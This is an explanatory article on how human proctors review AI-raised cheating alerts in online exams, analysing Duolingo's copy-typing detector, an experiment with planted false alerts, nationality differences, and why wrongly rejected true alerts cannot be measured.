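# Ground truth for AI misconduct alerts in online exams, and the problem of measuring wrongly rejected alerts

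## How AI alerts are reviewed in online exams

Online proctoring is the supervision of exams that people take on their own computers, usually at home. A webcam, a microphone and a screen recording replace the invigilator in the room. In live proctoring, a person watches the test taker during the exam. In recorded (or asynchronous) proctoring, the exam provider stores the video and a proctor reviews it afterwards. Many providers also use artificial intelligence (AI) to check this material for signs of cheating. When the software finds one, it raises an alert, a notice that a session, or a moment in it, may contain misconduct. Researchers also call alerts "signals" or "flags". A proctor then examines the recording and accepts or rejects the alert.

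Exam providers automate proctoring mostly to save labor. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a review of AI in testing, reports that online exams offer more openings for misconduct than exam halls do and so need more proctors per test taker. It also says human checks are necessary because the software sometimes flags innocent people, and it finds little peer-reviewed evidence on how well remote proctoring catches cheating. This is hard to measure partly because providers have a record of each proctor's decision but usually no record of whether the test taker cheated. When a proctor rejects an alert, the provider doesn't know whether the proctor cleared an honest person or let a cheat through.

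### One session, from recording to decision

The Duolingo English Test is a convenient example because Duolingo, the language-learning company that runs it, has published its procedures and an experiment on its own proctors. The test takes about an hour, and Duolingo says more than 6,500 universities and other institutions accept the score (EdexLive, *Duolingo English Test accepted by over 6,500 universities worldwide*).

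Duolingo's *Official Guide for Test Takers* (2026) requires test takers to start a session by submitting a government photo ID, passing a "liveness check", and scanning the room and both ears with a phone, which then films the computer for the rest of the exam. The PIE News reported the launch of the ear scan in 2026, as a defense against earpieces the size of a grain of rice. During the exam, the test's technical manual (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025, in *Duolingo English Test*) prohibits looking away from the screen, speaking unless a task requires it, using another device, reading notes, or having anyone else in the room.

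No proctor watches the exam live. The test taker uploads a recording, and software first checks it for more than 75 features of behavior and surroundings, by Duolingo's count. The software can detect a second person in the room. Naismith and colleagues describe sound detection that compares the audio with known notification and device sounds, which may reveal a phone. Another model estimates the direction of the test taker's eyes in each video frame. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (Shih, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Duolingo tool plots every frame as a point on a chart. A proctor who sees a suspicious glance can select the region around that point, and the tool highlights all the other moments when the test taker looked the same way. This mainly helps the proctor search the video, rather than identifying misconduct. The tool gives only the angle of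 the gaze, not the spot on or off the screen where the person is looking.

Other checks concern the answers and how the test taker produced them. Duolingo compares written answers with internet text and earlier test takers' answers, and looks for text that a chatbot probably wrote. It also analyzes typing rhythm. People pause differently when they compose a sentence than when they copy one, and a model can detect the difference from the length of each key press and the gaps between presses. Typing out text from an outside source is called copy-typing. The copy-typing alert matters most in what follows, because it is the one Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) used to test Duolingo's proctors in *When Machines Mislead*.

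Duolingo wrote in May 2026 that a proctor reviews every session individually and can pause the recording, slow it down or speed it up. A copy-typing alert has no effect until a trained proctor has looked at it. Duolingo tells its proctors to treat the alert as preliminary and to search the recording for independent evidence of cheating, such as odd eye movements. The proctors make the final decision, and may accept the alert if they find such evidence or reject it if they don't. Test takers get their result within 48 hours, or within 12 if they pay for the faster service.

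Accounts differ on how many people review each session. Naismith and colleagues say at least two proctors review it independently, with a senior proctor or manager for difficult cases. TOEFL Resources, an independent blog, reports that Duolingo staff said in an online question session that about 90 percent of tests are reviewed by one proctor, about 10 percent by two, and a few by more. The practice may have changed between the two statements. Belzak and colleagues had only one proctor's decision for each alert that Duolingo's copy-typing model raised in normal operation, so they could not compare it with a second opinion.

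### Two places where things go wrong

Both the detector and the reviewer can make mistakes, and it is useful to distinguish between them. *AI Cards* (2024) proposes a way to document AI systems in line with the European Union's AI Act, which generally treats this kind of exam monitoring as high-risk. Its list of risks for an invented proctoring tool includes more false alarms for students who wear glasses, which is a detector error, and instructors relying too much on the tool's output, which is a reviewer error. Improving how the software handles glasses would not correct this overreliance.

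Detectors make mistakes because they measure behavior that can suggest cheating but doesn't prove it. A person who looks away from the screen may be reading a hidden note or trying to think of a word. Detectors also miss people who cheat but behave normally enough to raise no alert.

Reviewers face the same ambiguity, and their judgments also differ from one another. In a summary of its research on proctors, Duolingo reports that two proctors were more likely to agree about plagiarism than about excessive looking away, and that the variation shrank over time as the company retrained outliers and introduced automated tools. About 90 percent of proctors agreed with the plagiarism detector when it identified plagiarism, but the figure would look the same if they were simply deferring to the software. In *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025)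 found that proctors were less likely to identify violations among test takers of similar nationality to their own than among others. They report that this bias may have been weaker in decisions that drew on AI alerts, but call for more research before anyone relies on that.

When an alert is for copy-typing, the model and the proctor use different evidence. The model analyzes keystroke timings, which hardly anyone could judge by eye, while the proctor reviews video and sound. This lets the proctor correct the model's mistakes, but it also means the proctor can wrongly reject a correct alert if the cheating showed up only in the timings.

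### The four outcomes of a review

An alert is true if the alleged misconduct took place and false otherwise. The proctor accepts or rejects the alert, so there are four possible outcomes.

When a proctor accepts a true alert, the system has worked. The applicant who cheated loses the fee and the score, and no university receives an inaccurate English score.

When a proctor accepts a false alert, an honest test taker faces the same penalties as a cheater. According to Duolingo's *What are the consequences for violating the rules*, the company may refuse to certify the result, invalidate earlier certified results, or suspend or permanently block the account, all without a refund. Suspensions for repeated violations can last up to 365 days, and Duolingo permanently bars anyone who cheats intentionally from taking the test. Test takers can appeal certain invalid results within 72 hours, but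 not results in the milder category of "rule violations". They may retake the test in those cases if they have attempts left, though this may not help an applicant with a university deadline.

A rejected false alert costs some of a proctor's time. The test taker gets the score that he or she earned.

The remaining case is a wrongful rejection, in which the proctor rejects a true alert and the test taker who cheated receives a certified score. A university may then admit a student who cannot follow the teaching, perhaps in place of an applicant who could, and everyone else's score becomes a little less believable. The term does not imply that the proctor was at fault. If a test taker copies from a sheet of paper that neither camera shows, a proctor who finds nothing suspicious in the recording and rejects the alert has followed the guidelines, but the rejection is still wrongful because the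 test taker cheated.

### The measures, on 10,000 invented sessions

The ground truth is what actually happened in a session. Researchers can seldom observe it directly, so they decide each case by some procedure, called the study's reference standard. Shih and colleagues, for example, had no ground truth for their gaze tool and proposed having a group of proctors label the suspicious stretches of video and taking the majority view. A majority of proctors can be wrong, particularly when the recording does not contain the decisive fact. An invented example does not have this problem, because whoever invents it decides who cheated.

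Suppose that 100 of 10,000 exam sessions involve copy-typing. The prevalence, the share of all sessions that contain the misconduct in question, is then 1 percent. If a detector flags 80 of those 100 sessions, its sensitivity, the share of sessions with misconduct that it catches, is 80 percent. The test takers in the other 9,900 sessions count as honest for this alert, even if they cheated in some other way. If the detector flags 99 of their sessions, its false positive rate is 1 percent, and its specificity, which is one minus that rate, is 99 percent. The prevalence and sensitivity here are made up, but the false positive rate is Belzak and colleagues' estimate for Duolingo's copy-typing model at the setting they used.

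The detector has now raised 179 alerts, of which 80 are true. Its precision, the share of alerts that are true (medical researchers call it the positive predictive value), is 80 divided by 179, or about 45 percent. More than half of the alerts point at honest people, although the detector flags only one honest person in a hundred. There is no contradiction in this. The false positive rate is a share of the honest sessions and precision is a share of the alerts, and honest sessions are so numerous that 1 percent of them outnumbers most of a small group of cheats. In general:

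precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With the detector held fixed, precision moves a great deal with prevalence.

| Prevalence | Sessions with copy-typing | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 2,400 | 70 | 97% |

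Half of this detector's alerts are true when the prevalence of cheating is about 1.2 percent. A provider could change this break-even point by adjusting the threshold at which the software raises an alert. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more cheaters.

It is hard to say which row resembles a real exam. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites Newton and Essex's systematic review of surveys, in which 29.9 percent of students admitted to cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7 percent during it. Newton and Essex thought that respondents probably underreported. Those figures would put the example in or beyond the bottom row, but they count students rather than sessions, cover cheating in general rather than copy-typing, and do not describe an exam with two cameras and a proctor for every recording. Supervision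 may also reduce cheating. The same paper cites a comparison by Dendir and Maxwell, covering 648 students in two online courses, in which average scores under webcam proctoring were 10 to 20 percentage points lower than in earlier cohorts without it. Less cheating would explain the drop, though a comparison of different cohorts cannot rule out other causes. A low prevalence of copy-typing in a closely watched exam is therefore plausible, but it is an assumption, and any claim about the share of false alerts depends on it.

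Suppose a proctor reviews the alerts in the example with 1 percent prevalence. The proctor rejects two thirds of the false alerts and one tenth of the true ones (both rates are again invented), and does not catch any copy-typing that the detector missed.

| | Copy-typing took place | No copy-typing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, proctor accepts | 72 | 33 | 105 |
| Alert, proctor rejects | 8 | 66 | 74 |
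| No alert | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Review reduces the number of honest test takers who face a penalty from 99, under automatic penalties, to 33. The false positive rate of the whole process falls from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. However, the proctor also releases eight cheats whom the detector had caught, which lowers the sensitivity of the whole process from 80 percent to 72 percent.

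A real exam provider has only the right-hand column of that table. It knows that its proctors accepted 105 alerts and rejected 74. Eight of the 74 rejections were wrong, but nothing in the provider's files identifies them.

When a proctor watches a recording, sees nothing wrong and rejects the alert, either the detector or the proctor was mistaken, and later evidence is unlikely to show which. An honest person who loses a score to a false alert knows that a mistake has occurred and has a reason to complain. After a rejection, an honest test taker has no grievance, and a dishonest one has every reason to keep quiet. The university receives a certified score, and if the student struggles with English the following year, that is weak evidence of cheating on an exam taken months before. Belzak and colleagues had Duolingo's own alerts and its proctors' decisions to work with, but could not determine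 whether the proctors who rejected real alerts had dismissed false ones or overlooked true ones.

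## Planting false alerts in clean sessions

Researchers can partly solve this problem by planting alerts themselves. If they attach an alert to a session they have good reason to believe was honest, they know the alert is false, and a proctor who accepts it has made a mistake. Belzak and colleagues tested Duolingo's proctors this way in two studies in 2025, each with 170 planted copy-typing alerts. In the winter study, the proctors accepted about half of the planted alerts. Duolingo then revised its guidelines, and in the July study the proctors accepted 29 percent.

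### How the experiment worked

Belzak and colleagues randomly selected sessions in which the copy-typing model had raised no alert, the proctors had found no misconduct, and Duolingo had certified the score. They excluded sessions that had been sent to a secondary review as borderline or complex. The researchers attached a fake copy-typing alert to each selected session and mixed these sessions in with the proctors' ordinary work. The fake alerts pointed to specific moments in the recording, as if the model had raised them, according to ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026), a software vendor's summary of a Duolingo talk about the experiment.

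The proctors did not know that any alerts were fake. This is fairly easy to hide at Duolingo because its proctors work only from recordings, so an old session can pass for a new one. The test takers already had their certified scores, and the proctors' new decisions did not change them.

The winter study ran from January 30 to February 13, 2025. Duolingo revised the guidelines on March 28, and the July study ran from July 15 to July 31. Belzak and colleagues used different sessions in July because the test had changed since the winter study, and because a proctor who recognized a recording might have become suspicious.

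### The two versions of the guidelines

Under both versions, proctors were to review the relevant stretch of video for behaviors that indicate copy-typing. The versions differed in which behaviors they listed and in what a proctor should do when the video showed none of them.

| | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular typing patterns | Listed | Removed |
| Unusual body movements | Listed | Listed |
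| Irregular eye movements | Listed | Listed |
| Presence of an external resource | Not listed | Added |
| If the proctor sees nothing suspicious | No instruction | "Do not apply this signal flag if no suspicious behaviors are observed." |

Removing typing patterns from the list may matter more than it seems, because the copy-typing model raises an alert when it classifies typing as irregular. Under the original guidelines, a proctor could count the alert itself as evidence of irregular typing and accept it without finding anything new. The revised list includes only behaviors that the proctor has to see in the video and that the model did not use. Under the added instruction, the test taker keeps the score if the proctor finds nothing.

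### The overall result

Belzak and colleagues estimated the rejection rates with a logistic mixed-effects model, a standard tool for yes-or-no decisions when the same people make many of them. Proctors differ in how strict they are. If one very strict proctor reviewed twenty planted alerts and accepted them all, that would be mostly evidence about one person, and counting it as twenty independent decisions would make the study look more precise than it was. The model therefore gives each proctor a personal leaning toward rejection or acceptance, and assumes that these leanings follow a bell curve across proctors:

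log-odds of rejection = baseline + effect of the revised guidelines + the proctor's own leaning

The odds of rejection are the probability that a proctor rejects an alert divided by the probability that the proctor accepts it, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In the winter study the odds were about 1 to 1, which is a rejection rate of 50 percent and log-odds of zero. The revised guidelines raised the log-odds by an estimated 0.880, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4 and gives a rejection rate of 71 percent. Both percentages are for a proctor with an average tendency to reject alerts, so they may differ a little from the raw share of alerts that proctors rejected.

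The p-value for this effect was .001, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if rejection had been equally common in both periods. The size of the effect is less certain, because a p-value of .001 on an estimate of 0.880 implies a standard error of about 0.27. If the winter rate was exactly 50 percent, the July rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 59 to 80 percent.

Proctors probably differ in how strictly they judge alerts. *Measuring Variability in Proctor Decision Making on High‐Stakes Assessments* (2024), a study of proctors on an online English test, describes such differences as trait-like, with some proctors consistently lenient and others consistently strict. Duolingo compares the variation among its proctors to that among medical staff who measure a patient's breathing rate. Belzak and colleagues do not report how many proctors reviewed the planted alerts or how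 much they differed, so readers cannot tell whether most proctors accepted some of the alerts or a few accepted nearly all of theirs. Retraining a few outliers would help a lot only in the second case.

A proctor's mistake can affect only the honest test takers whom the model flags, so an acceptance rate of 50 percent does not mean that the exam accuses half of its honest test takers. ZenML's summary of the talk comes close to claiming that it does by stating that a model with a 1 percent false positive rate "still led to 50% false accusations". In the earlier example with 9,900 honest sessions, the model raises 99 false alerts. If proctors reject half of them, about 50 honest people face a penalty, or 0.5 percent of the honest test takers. If proctors reject 71 percent, about 29 do. These figures assume that proctors handle the model's own false alerts as they handled the planted ones, which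 is doubtful for reasons given below.

### Differences by nationality

Belzak and colleagues also compared three groups of test takers: Chinese, Indian, and a "Western" group of Americans, Canadians and French. These were the largest groups in the data, but together they included only 68 people in the winter study and 66 in July. The other hundred or so test takers in each study had other nationalities. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes.

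| Test takers | Planted alerts rejected, winter | Planted alerts rejected, July | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 17 of 25 (68%) | 26 of 30 (87%) | .104 |
| Chinese | 5 of 28 (18%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | .001 |
| Indian | 6 of 15 (40%) | 11 of 19 (58%) | .303 |

The most troubling result in the experiment came from the winter study, where proctors accepted 23 of 28 planted alerts against Chinese test takers whose sessions Duolingo had already certified. The true rate is uncertain with so few people, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the rejection rate is about 8 to 36 percent, well below the Western group's 68 percent. The difference between the two groups had a p-value below .001.

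The rise for Chinese test takers is also the only one of the three that is statistically significant at the .05 level. Belzak and colleagues correctly report in their results that the rise for Western test takers was not significant (p = .104), but in their discussion they call both rises significant, which appears to be a slip. The Western rate may still have risen, since an increase of 19 percentage points is hard to confirm with 55 people.

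The evidence is mixed for the abstract's claim that the revised guidelines were associated with more consistent decisions across groups. The gap between Western and Chinese test takers shrank from 50 percentage points in winter to 16 in July, when it was no longer significant (p = .187). The gap between Western and Indian test takers did not shrink under the revised guidelines. It was 28 points in winter, which was not quite significant (p = .088), and 29 points in July, which was significant (p = .029).

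Even the evidence of improvement for Chinese test takers relative to Western ones is weaker than it looks. The gap was significant in one study and not in the next, but that does not by itself show that it changed, and Belzak and colleagues did not test the change directly. A rough test of the change, using the counts above, gives a p-value of about .05 when the gap is measured in percentage points and about .20 when it is measured in log-odds, the scale the researchers used. The rejection rate for Chinese test takers almost certainly rose, but it is still unclear whether it rose by more than the rate for everyone else.

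Belzak and colleagues suggest that the nationality differences may come from a mismatch between proctors and test takers. Of the proctors, 46 percent came from the Americas and 24 percent from Europe, but only 13 percent from Asia. This explanation fits their fairness study, in which they found a bias in favor of similar nationalities but no such bias for gender or age. However, the planted-alert analysis accounts only for the test taker's nationality. It does not compare, say, Asian and American proctors who reviewed the same groups, so it cannot show whether the mismatch was the cause. The groups may also have behaved differently on camera. Someone less used to an English keyboard might look down at the keys more often, and a proctor who has just read an alert might mistake this for reading from notes.

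The winter result weakens the fairness study's tentative suggestion that AI alerts reduce this bias, at least for copy-typing. Every test taker in the comparison had the same kind of false alert, but proctors were far more likely to believe alerts about Chinese test takers.

### Why proctors accepted false alerts

Belzak and colleagues interpret the accepted alerts as a sign of overreliance on AI. In support, they cite a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. The claim was stronger in the Duolingo talk. ZenML's *Designing Human-AI Interaction for Critical Decision-Making in High-Stakes Testing* (2026), another summary of what seems to be the same talk, relates the result to "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI system's answer with hardly any scrutiny. The speaker,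 evidently Ortmann Lee, cited research from the Wharton business school in which participants accepted wrong AI answers 80 percent of the time. She also said that Duolingo's proctors consistently score above 90 percent on accuracy checks, which would mean they were not simply bad at the job.

Automation bias is a likely explanation, because the same recordings had passed an earlier review and the alert was the main change. But Belzak and colleagues did not have a control group. They could have sent a comparable set of certified sessions back to the proctors without alerts and counted how many were flagged for copy-typing. Some probably would have been, since a stricter proctor might object to something a lenient one had let pass. Ordinary disagreement seems unlikely to reach 50 percent on a test that routinely certifies scores, but it could account for some of the acceptances, and without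 the control group nobody knows how many.

Other proctors may have accepted false alerts in good faith because they followed the original guidelines. A proctor who accepted an alert because the typing was "irregular" was using a criterion that Duolingo had supplied. People who are thinking hard also often move their eyes and bodies, so a proctor who looks for these movements because of an alert will usually find some. That proctor has reviewed the video as instructed and has still been misled by the alert. Belzak and colleagues report the decisions but not how long the proctors watched or which behaviors they cited, so readers cannot distinguish these proctors from those who accepted the alert without really looking.

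A proctor can even reasonably believe an alert when the video shows nothing. Suppose that 81 percent of real alerts are true, as in the example with 5 percent prevalence, and that the video looks innocent in 30 percent of the true cases and 80 percent of the false ones (both figures are invented). Out of 100 alerts, the video will then look innocent in about 24 true cases and about 15 false ones. A proctor who guesses that the test taker cheated despite an innocent-looking video will be right about 60 percent of the time.

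Duolingo forbids this reasoning, with good reason. If proctors rely on the model whenever the video is unclear, their review adds little to the model's judgment, and an honest person whom the model has misjudged has no real protection. But a proctor who reasons this way is not lazy or irrational, and would need different training from one who doesn't watch the video. The revised instruction not to apply a flag without suspicious behavior directly addresses this reasoning.

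### Whether the new guidelines caused the improvement

The results suggest that better instructions made proctors more careful, but Belzak and colleagues say that other differences between the two periods may also have contributed. The experiment couldn't rule these out, because it compared proctors before and after the change instead of giving the two versions of the guidelines to randomly chosen proctors at the same time. ZenML's summaries are less cautious and present the result as a simple matter of changing some text, with no retraining of the model.

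One such difference is the test itself. Duolingo's *Test Update* announced that from July 1, 2025, two weeks before the July study, Duolingo would replace one speaking task with a simulated conversation and remove another. Arno's *Changes to the Duolingo English Test*, a list kept by a test-preparation company, adds that Duolingo dropped the minimum response times for five tasks on the same day, including the writing sample and the interactive writing task. If the July sessions used the new version, dropping the minimum times could have affected what proctors saw. A test taker who has finished writing but has to wait may look around the room, and a proctor could mistake this for looking at notes. Without a minimum time, the test taker can move on instead of waiting.

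The proctors may have changed too. Duolingo checks their decisions every month and was already retraining outliers before this experiment, so some of the improvement between February and July might have happened even under the old guidelines.

Two other possible causes of the rise look weaker. Belzak and colleagues compared the model's average suspicion scores for the two sets of sessions and found almost no difference (p = .433). The mix of nationalities changed, with 28 Chinese test takers in winter and 17 in July, but this explains only a small part of the rise. Across the three nationality groups, proctors rejected 41 percent of the planted alerts in winter and 74 percent in July. With July's mix of the three groups, the winter figure would have been about 47 percent.

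The guidelines therefore remain the most plausible main cause, since they changed in the right direction and the proctors' decisions followed. The experiment cannot show how much of the rise they produced. It also cannot separate the effects of the removal of typing patterns, the new criterion, and the explicit rule for cases with no evidence, because Duolingo introduced all three on the same day.

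### How clean the clean sessions were

Everything so far assumes that the planted alerts were false. The reference standard for this is Duolingo's own certification, which means that the model had raised no copy-typing alert and one or more proctors had watched the recording and found nothing wrong. Belzak and colleagues left out sessions that had gone to secondary review, which removed the doubtful cases but also the sessions that had received the most scrutiny.

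A few of the 340 test takers may well have copied from a text without anyone noticing. They faced fewer precautions than test takers do today, since Duolingo began to require a room scan only in September 2025, according to Arno. The invented example gives an idea of how many might have copied. With a prevalence of 1 percent, 20 of the 9,821 sessions without an alert involve copy-typing, so a random sample of 170 would most likely contain none. With a prevalence of 30 percent, which is surely too high for this exam, the sample would contain about 14. Even then, most of the roughly 85 alerts that proctors accepted in the winter study would have been false.

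Certification is therefore a good enough standard for estimating how often proctors accept false alerts, but it can miss cheating that the recording does not show. The proctors who certified the sessions and the proctors in the experiment watched the same kind of recording for the same kinds of behavior. If a test taker copied from a page off camera, the original proctor would have certified the session, and the next proctor would probably have rejected the planted alert. Belzak and colleagues would have counted this wrongful rejection as correct.

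### Planted alerts may be easier to reject than real ones

Belzak and colleagues planted false alerts in sessions where the typing had generally looked ordinary, so these are not typical false alerts. The copy-typing model gives each session a score in log-odds and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The average score was −6.20 in the winter study and −6.36 in July. If these scores are read as literal probabilities, the chance of copy-typing in an average session was about 0.2 percent.

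The model's own false alerts flag honest people whose typing resembled copying, and these people may also look more suspicious on video. Someone who plans each sentence in full before typing it, or who keeps glancing down to find the keys, might produce both an odd rhythm and odd eye movements. If so, proctors would find the model's own false alerts harder to reject than the planted ones, and the true rejection rates for false alerts would be lower than 50 and 71 percent. The exclusion of borderline cases also suggests that the true rates are lower. Belzak and colleagues acknowledge that fake alerts may not capture the full complexity of genuine ones, but they have no data on how much difference this makes. They also tested only copy-typing. Proctors might reject false alerts about a second person in the room much more reliably, because a second person is something they can often see or hear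 directly.

Planted alerts of this kind also cannot measure wrongful rejections, because the researchers intended all of them to be false. A proctor who rejected every alert without opening the video would have scored 100 percent in this experiment, while letting through every cheat the model had flagged. The rise from 50 to 71 percent could mean that proctors became better at recognizing honest test takers, or just more reluctant to accept any alert. Their rejection rate for real alerts also rose over the same period, from 9 to 13 percent, which is compatible with both explanations.

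## What the rejection rate of real alerts can and cannot show

Proctors' rejection rate for real alerts, those that the copy-typing model had raised itself, rose from 9 to 13 percent, a statistically significant increase (p = .003). Belzak and colleagues describe a "tradeoff between reducing false positives and avoiding false negatives" in their abstract, and write in their discussion that proctors became "more likely to dismiss valid cases". On their reading, the revised guidelines protected more honest test takers but let more cheats through.

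The paper is more cautious in its list of limitations, which acknowledges that proctors may simply have dismissed more false alerts. The tradeoff, which the study did not measure, is therefore only a possible explanation for the rise.

The rise in the rejection rate from 9 to 13 percent is probably real. Belzak and colleagues do not report the number of real alerts, but the p-value of .003 allows a rough estimate. If both periods had the same number of alerts, there were about 1,100 in each, or between 700 and 1,900 allowing for rounding. The p-value may be somewhat too small. The researchers did not account for how readily each proctor rejects alerts, because only one proctor reviewed each alert. But each proctor presumably reviewed many alerts, so the decisions were not independent. This matters most if different proctors worked in the two periods. More data would settle whether the rise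 is real, but would not show how many of the rejections were wrong.

### "Genuine" alerts and true alerts

Belzak and colleagues call the model's own alerts "genuine" to distinguish them from the fake ones they planted. A genuine alert in this sense can still be a false alarm. A reader who thinks "genuine" means that the person cheated will take a rise in rejections of genuine alerts to mean that more cheats escaped, even though the rejected alerts may have been false alarms.

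An alert counts as real if the AI raised it, even if the test taker did nothing wrong, so many real alerts may be false. Belzak and colleagues compare a 50 percent rejection rate for fake alerts with a 9 percent rate for real ones. Nearly all the fake alerts were false, but the share of real alerts that were false is unknown.

The proctors did not know which alerts were fake, yet they rejected the fake ones more than five times as often as the real ones under both versions of the guidelines. The recordings behind the real alerts must therefore have looked more suspicious on average. This suggests that the model responds to something also visible on video, which may be cheating or merely an unusual way of writing.

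### One equation with three unknowns

Belzak and colleagues do not take the analysis further, so the calculations below are not theirs. Let q be the precision, the share of real alerts that are true. Let m be the share of true alerts that proctors reject, which is the rate of wrongful rejection, and let c be the share of false alerts that they correctly reject. Out of 100 real alerts, 100·q are true, and proctors reject a fraction m of those. The other 100·(1 − q) are false, and proctors reject a fraction c of those. The overall rejection rate R is therefore:

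R = q·m + (1 − q)·c

In the invented example with 10,000 sessions, q was 45 percent, m was 10 percent and c was 67 percent, which gives an R of 41 percent.

The rejection rate alone cannot determine the three unknown numbers. Duolingo's rate of 9 percent, for example, would result if 9 of every 100 alerts were false and proctors rejected exactly those, which would make m zero. It would also result if only 9 of every 100 alerts were true and proctors rejected all of them while accepting the 91 false ones, which would make m 100 percent. The second case is absurd, because proctors would have to be wrong every time, but the rejection rate does not exclude it.

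R sets an upper limit on m under the modest assumption that proctors reject true alerts no more often than false ones. R is a weighted average of m and c, so it lies between them, and if m is no larger than c, it cannot exceed R. On this assumption, Duolingo's proctors wrongly rejected at most 9 percent of true alerts under the original guidelines and at most 13 percent under the revised ones. This limit is the most useful thing a low rejection rate can show. The tradeoff reading is wrong because it treats the rise in the limit as a rise in m itself.

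The assumption is plausible but not certain. A cheat who reads from a well-hidden source may look calmer on camera than an honest person who keeps looking at the ceiling while thinking. If enough cheats hide their sources this well, proctors could reject true alerts more often than false ones.

Researchers who study other kinds of cheating have the same difficulty. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) uses two commercial AI-text detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, and reports low false positive rates for them. It gives no false negative rate for the applicants' essays, because nobody knows which applicants used AI. The study therefore counts any AI users the detectors missed as non-users.

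### Borrowing a rate from the planted alerts

The planted alerts provide an estimate of c. If proctors treat the model's own false alerts as they treated the planted ones, c was 50 percent under the original guidelines and 71 percent under the revised ones. With R and c known, each possible value of q gives a value of m:

m = (R − (1 − q)·c) ÷ q

The table assumes q was the same in both periods. Its last column repeats the calculation with c set to 25 and 35.5 percent, half the rates for planted alerts, because the model's own false alerts may be harder to recognize than planted ones.

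| Share of real alerts that are false (1 − q) | True alerts rejected (m), with c as for planted alerts | True alerts rejected (m), with c half as high |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% → 13% | 9% → 13% |
| 10% | 4.4% → 6.6% | 7.2% → 10.5% |
| 18% | 0% → 0.3% | 5.5% → 8.1% |
| 36% | Impossible | 0% → 0.3% |

The published figures are consistent with three different accounts. If every real alert was true, every rejection was wrongful, and the rise from 9 to 13 percent was entirely harmful. If 10 percent were false, a little under half of the rejections were wrongful in each period. If 18 percent were false, proctors wrongly rejected almost no alerts in either period, and nearly all the additional rejections under the revised guidelines saved honest people from a penalty.

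A false share of 36 percent is possible with the lower c but not with the planted rates, because with those rates the false alerts alone would produce 18 rejections per 100 alerts under the original guidelines, twice as many as the proctors made. A lower c therefore allows more of the alerts to be false, but for any given false share it also means that more of the rejections were wrongful.

The results also depend on q, the share of real alerts that were false, having stayed the same. If q was 10 percent in winter and 13 percent in July, and c was the same as for the planted alerts, m would have stayed at about 4.4 percent. If q had instead fallen to 5 percent, m would have more than doubled, to 9.9 percent. Duolingo had changed the test shortly before the July study, which could have affected how people typed or how many cheated, so q could plausibly have shifted by a few points.

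The figures are evidence against the explanation that the revised guidelines made proctors more reluctant to accept every alert by the same amount. For planted alerts, the odds of rejection rose by a factor of about 2.4. If the same factor had applied to every real alert, the rejection rate for real alerts would have risen from 9 percent to as much as 19 percent, assuming the alerts were all alike. The actual rate was 13 percent. The proctors' added caution evidently did not affect all alerts equally, which makes sense because the new instruction concerned recordings with no suspicious behavior.

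This suggests another explanation, in which 82 percent of real alerts come with something visibly suspicious in the recording and proctors always accept them. The other 18 percent would have recordings that look as clean as those with planted alerts, and proctors would reject them at the same rates, 50 percent under the original guidelines and 71 percent under the revised ones. The overall rejection rates would then be 9 and 13 percent, as observed. The close match is partly luck, since the planted rates have wide margins of error, but the explanation is simple and plausible.

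It also shows why we cannot work out m from the rejection rates. The people in those clean-looking recordings may all be honest, or they may all be cheats who kept their notes out of the cameras' view. Proctors would see the same thing in both cases and reject the same number of alerts, so m could be anywhere from zero to 9 or 13 percent.

### What the detector's accuracy implies

An independent estimate of q would narrow the range. Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, describe the copy-typing model and report that it catches about 41 percent of copy-typing at a false positive rate of 1 percent. This is only half the sensitivity assumed in the invented example. Putting it into the formula for precision gives these results for the original guidelines:

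| Prevalence of copy-typing | Precision (q) | Rejection rate from false alerts alone, if c is 50% | Highest c that fits a 9% rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 35% | 13% |
| 5% | 68% | 16% | 28% |
| 10% | 82% | 9% | 50% |

If 1 percent of test takers copy-type, about 71 percent of the alerts are false. Proctors who reject half of the false alerts would reject at least 35 percent of all alerts, but Duolingo's proctors rejected 9 percent. Even a prevalence of 5 percent implies a rejection rate above 9 percent. The figures are consistent only if at least 10 percent of sessions involve copy-typing, if proctors accept the model's own false alerts much more readily than planted ones, or if the model is more precise than assumed here.

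The true prevalence of cheating matters greatly to test takers. With a prevalence of 1 percent, 10,000 sessions produce about 41 true alerts and 99 false ones. At a 9 percent rejection rate, proctors reject about 13 of the 140. Even if all 13 are false, 86 honest people face a penalty, more than twice the number of cheats the model caught. With a prevalence of 10 percent, the model raises 410 true alerts and 90 false ones, and proctors could reject 45 false alerts without rejecting any true ones. A low rejection rate may therefore mean that the model is good and the proctors are careful, or that the proctors accept nearly every alert. In the second case, proctors would be rejecting too few alerts, and a rise to 13 percent would be welcome.

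There is little evidence about the prevalence. The surveys cited in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* are consistent with a prevalence far above 10 percent, but they concern cheating in general. Niu and colleagues trained and tested their model on 12,000 samples with copy-typing and 126,000 without. The share with copy-typing, 8.7 percent, is close to 10 percent, but they selected the two groups by different criteria and do not claim that the proportions match those among all test takers.

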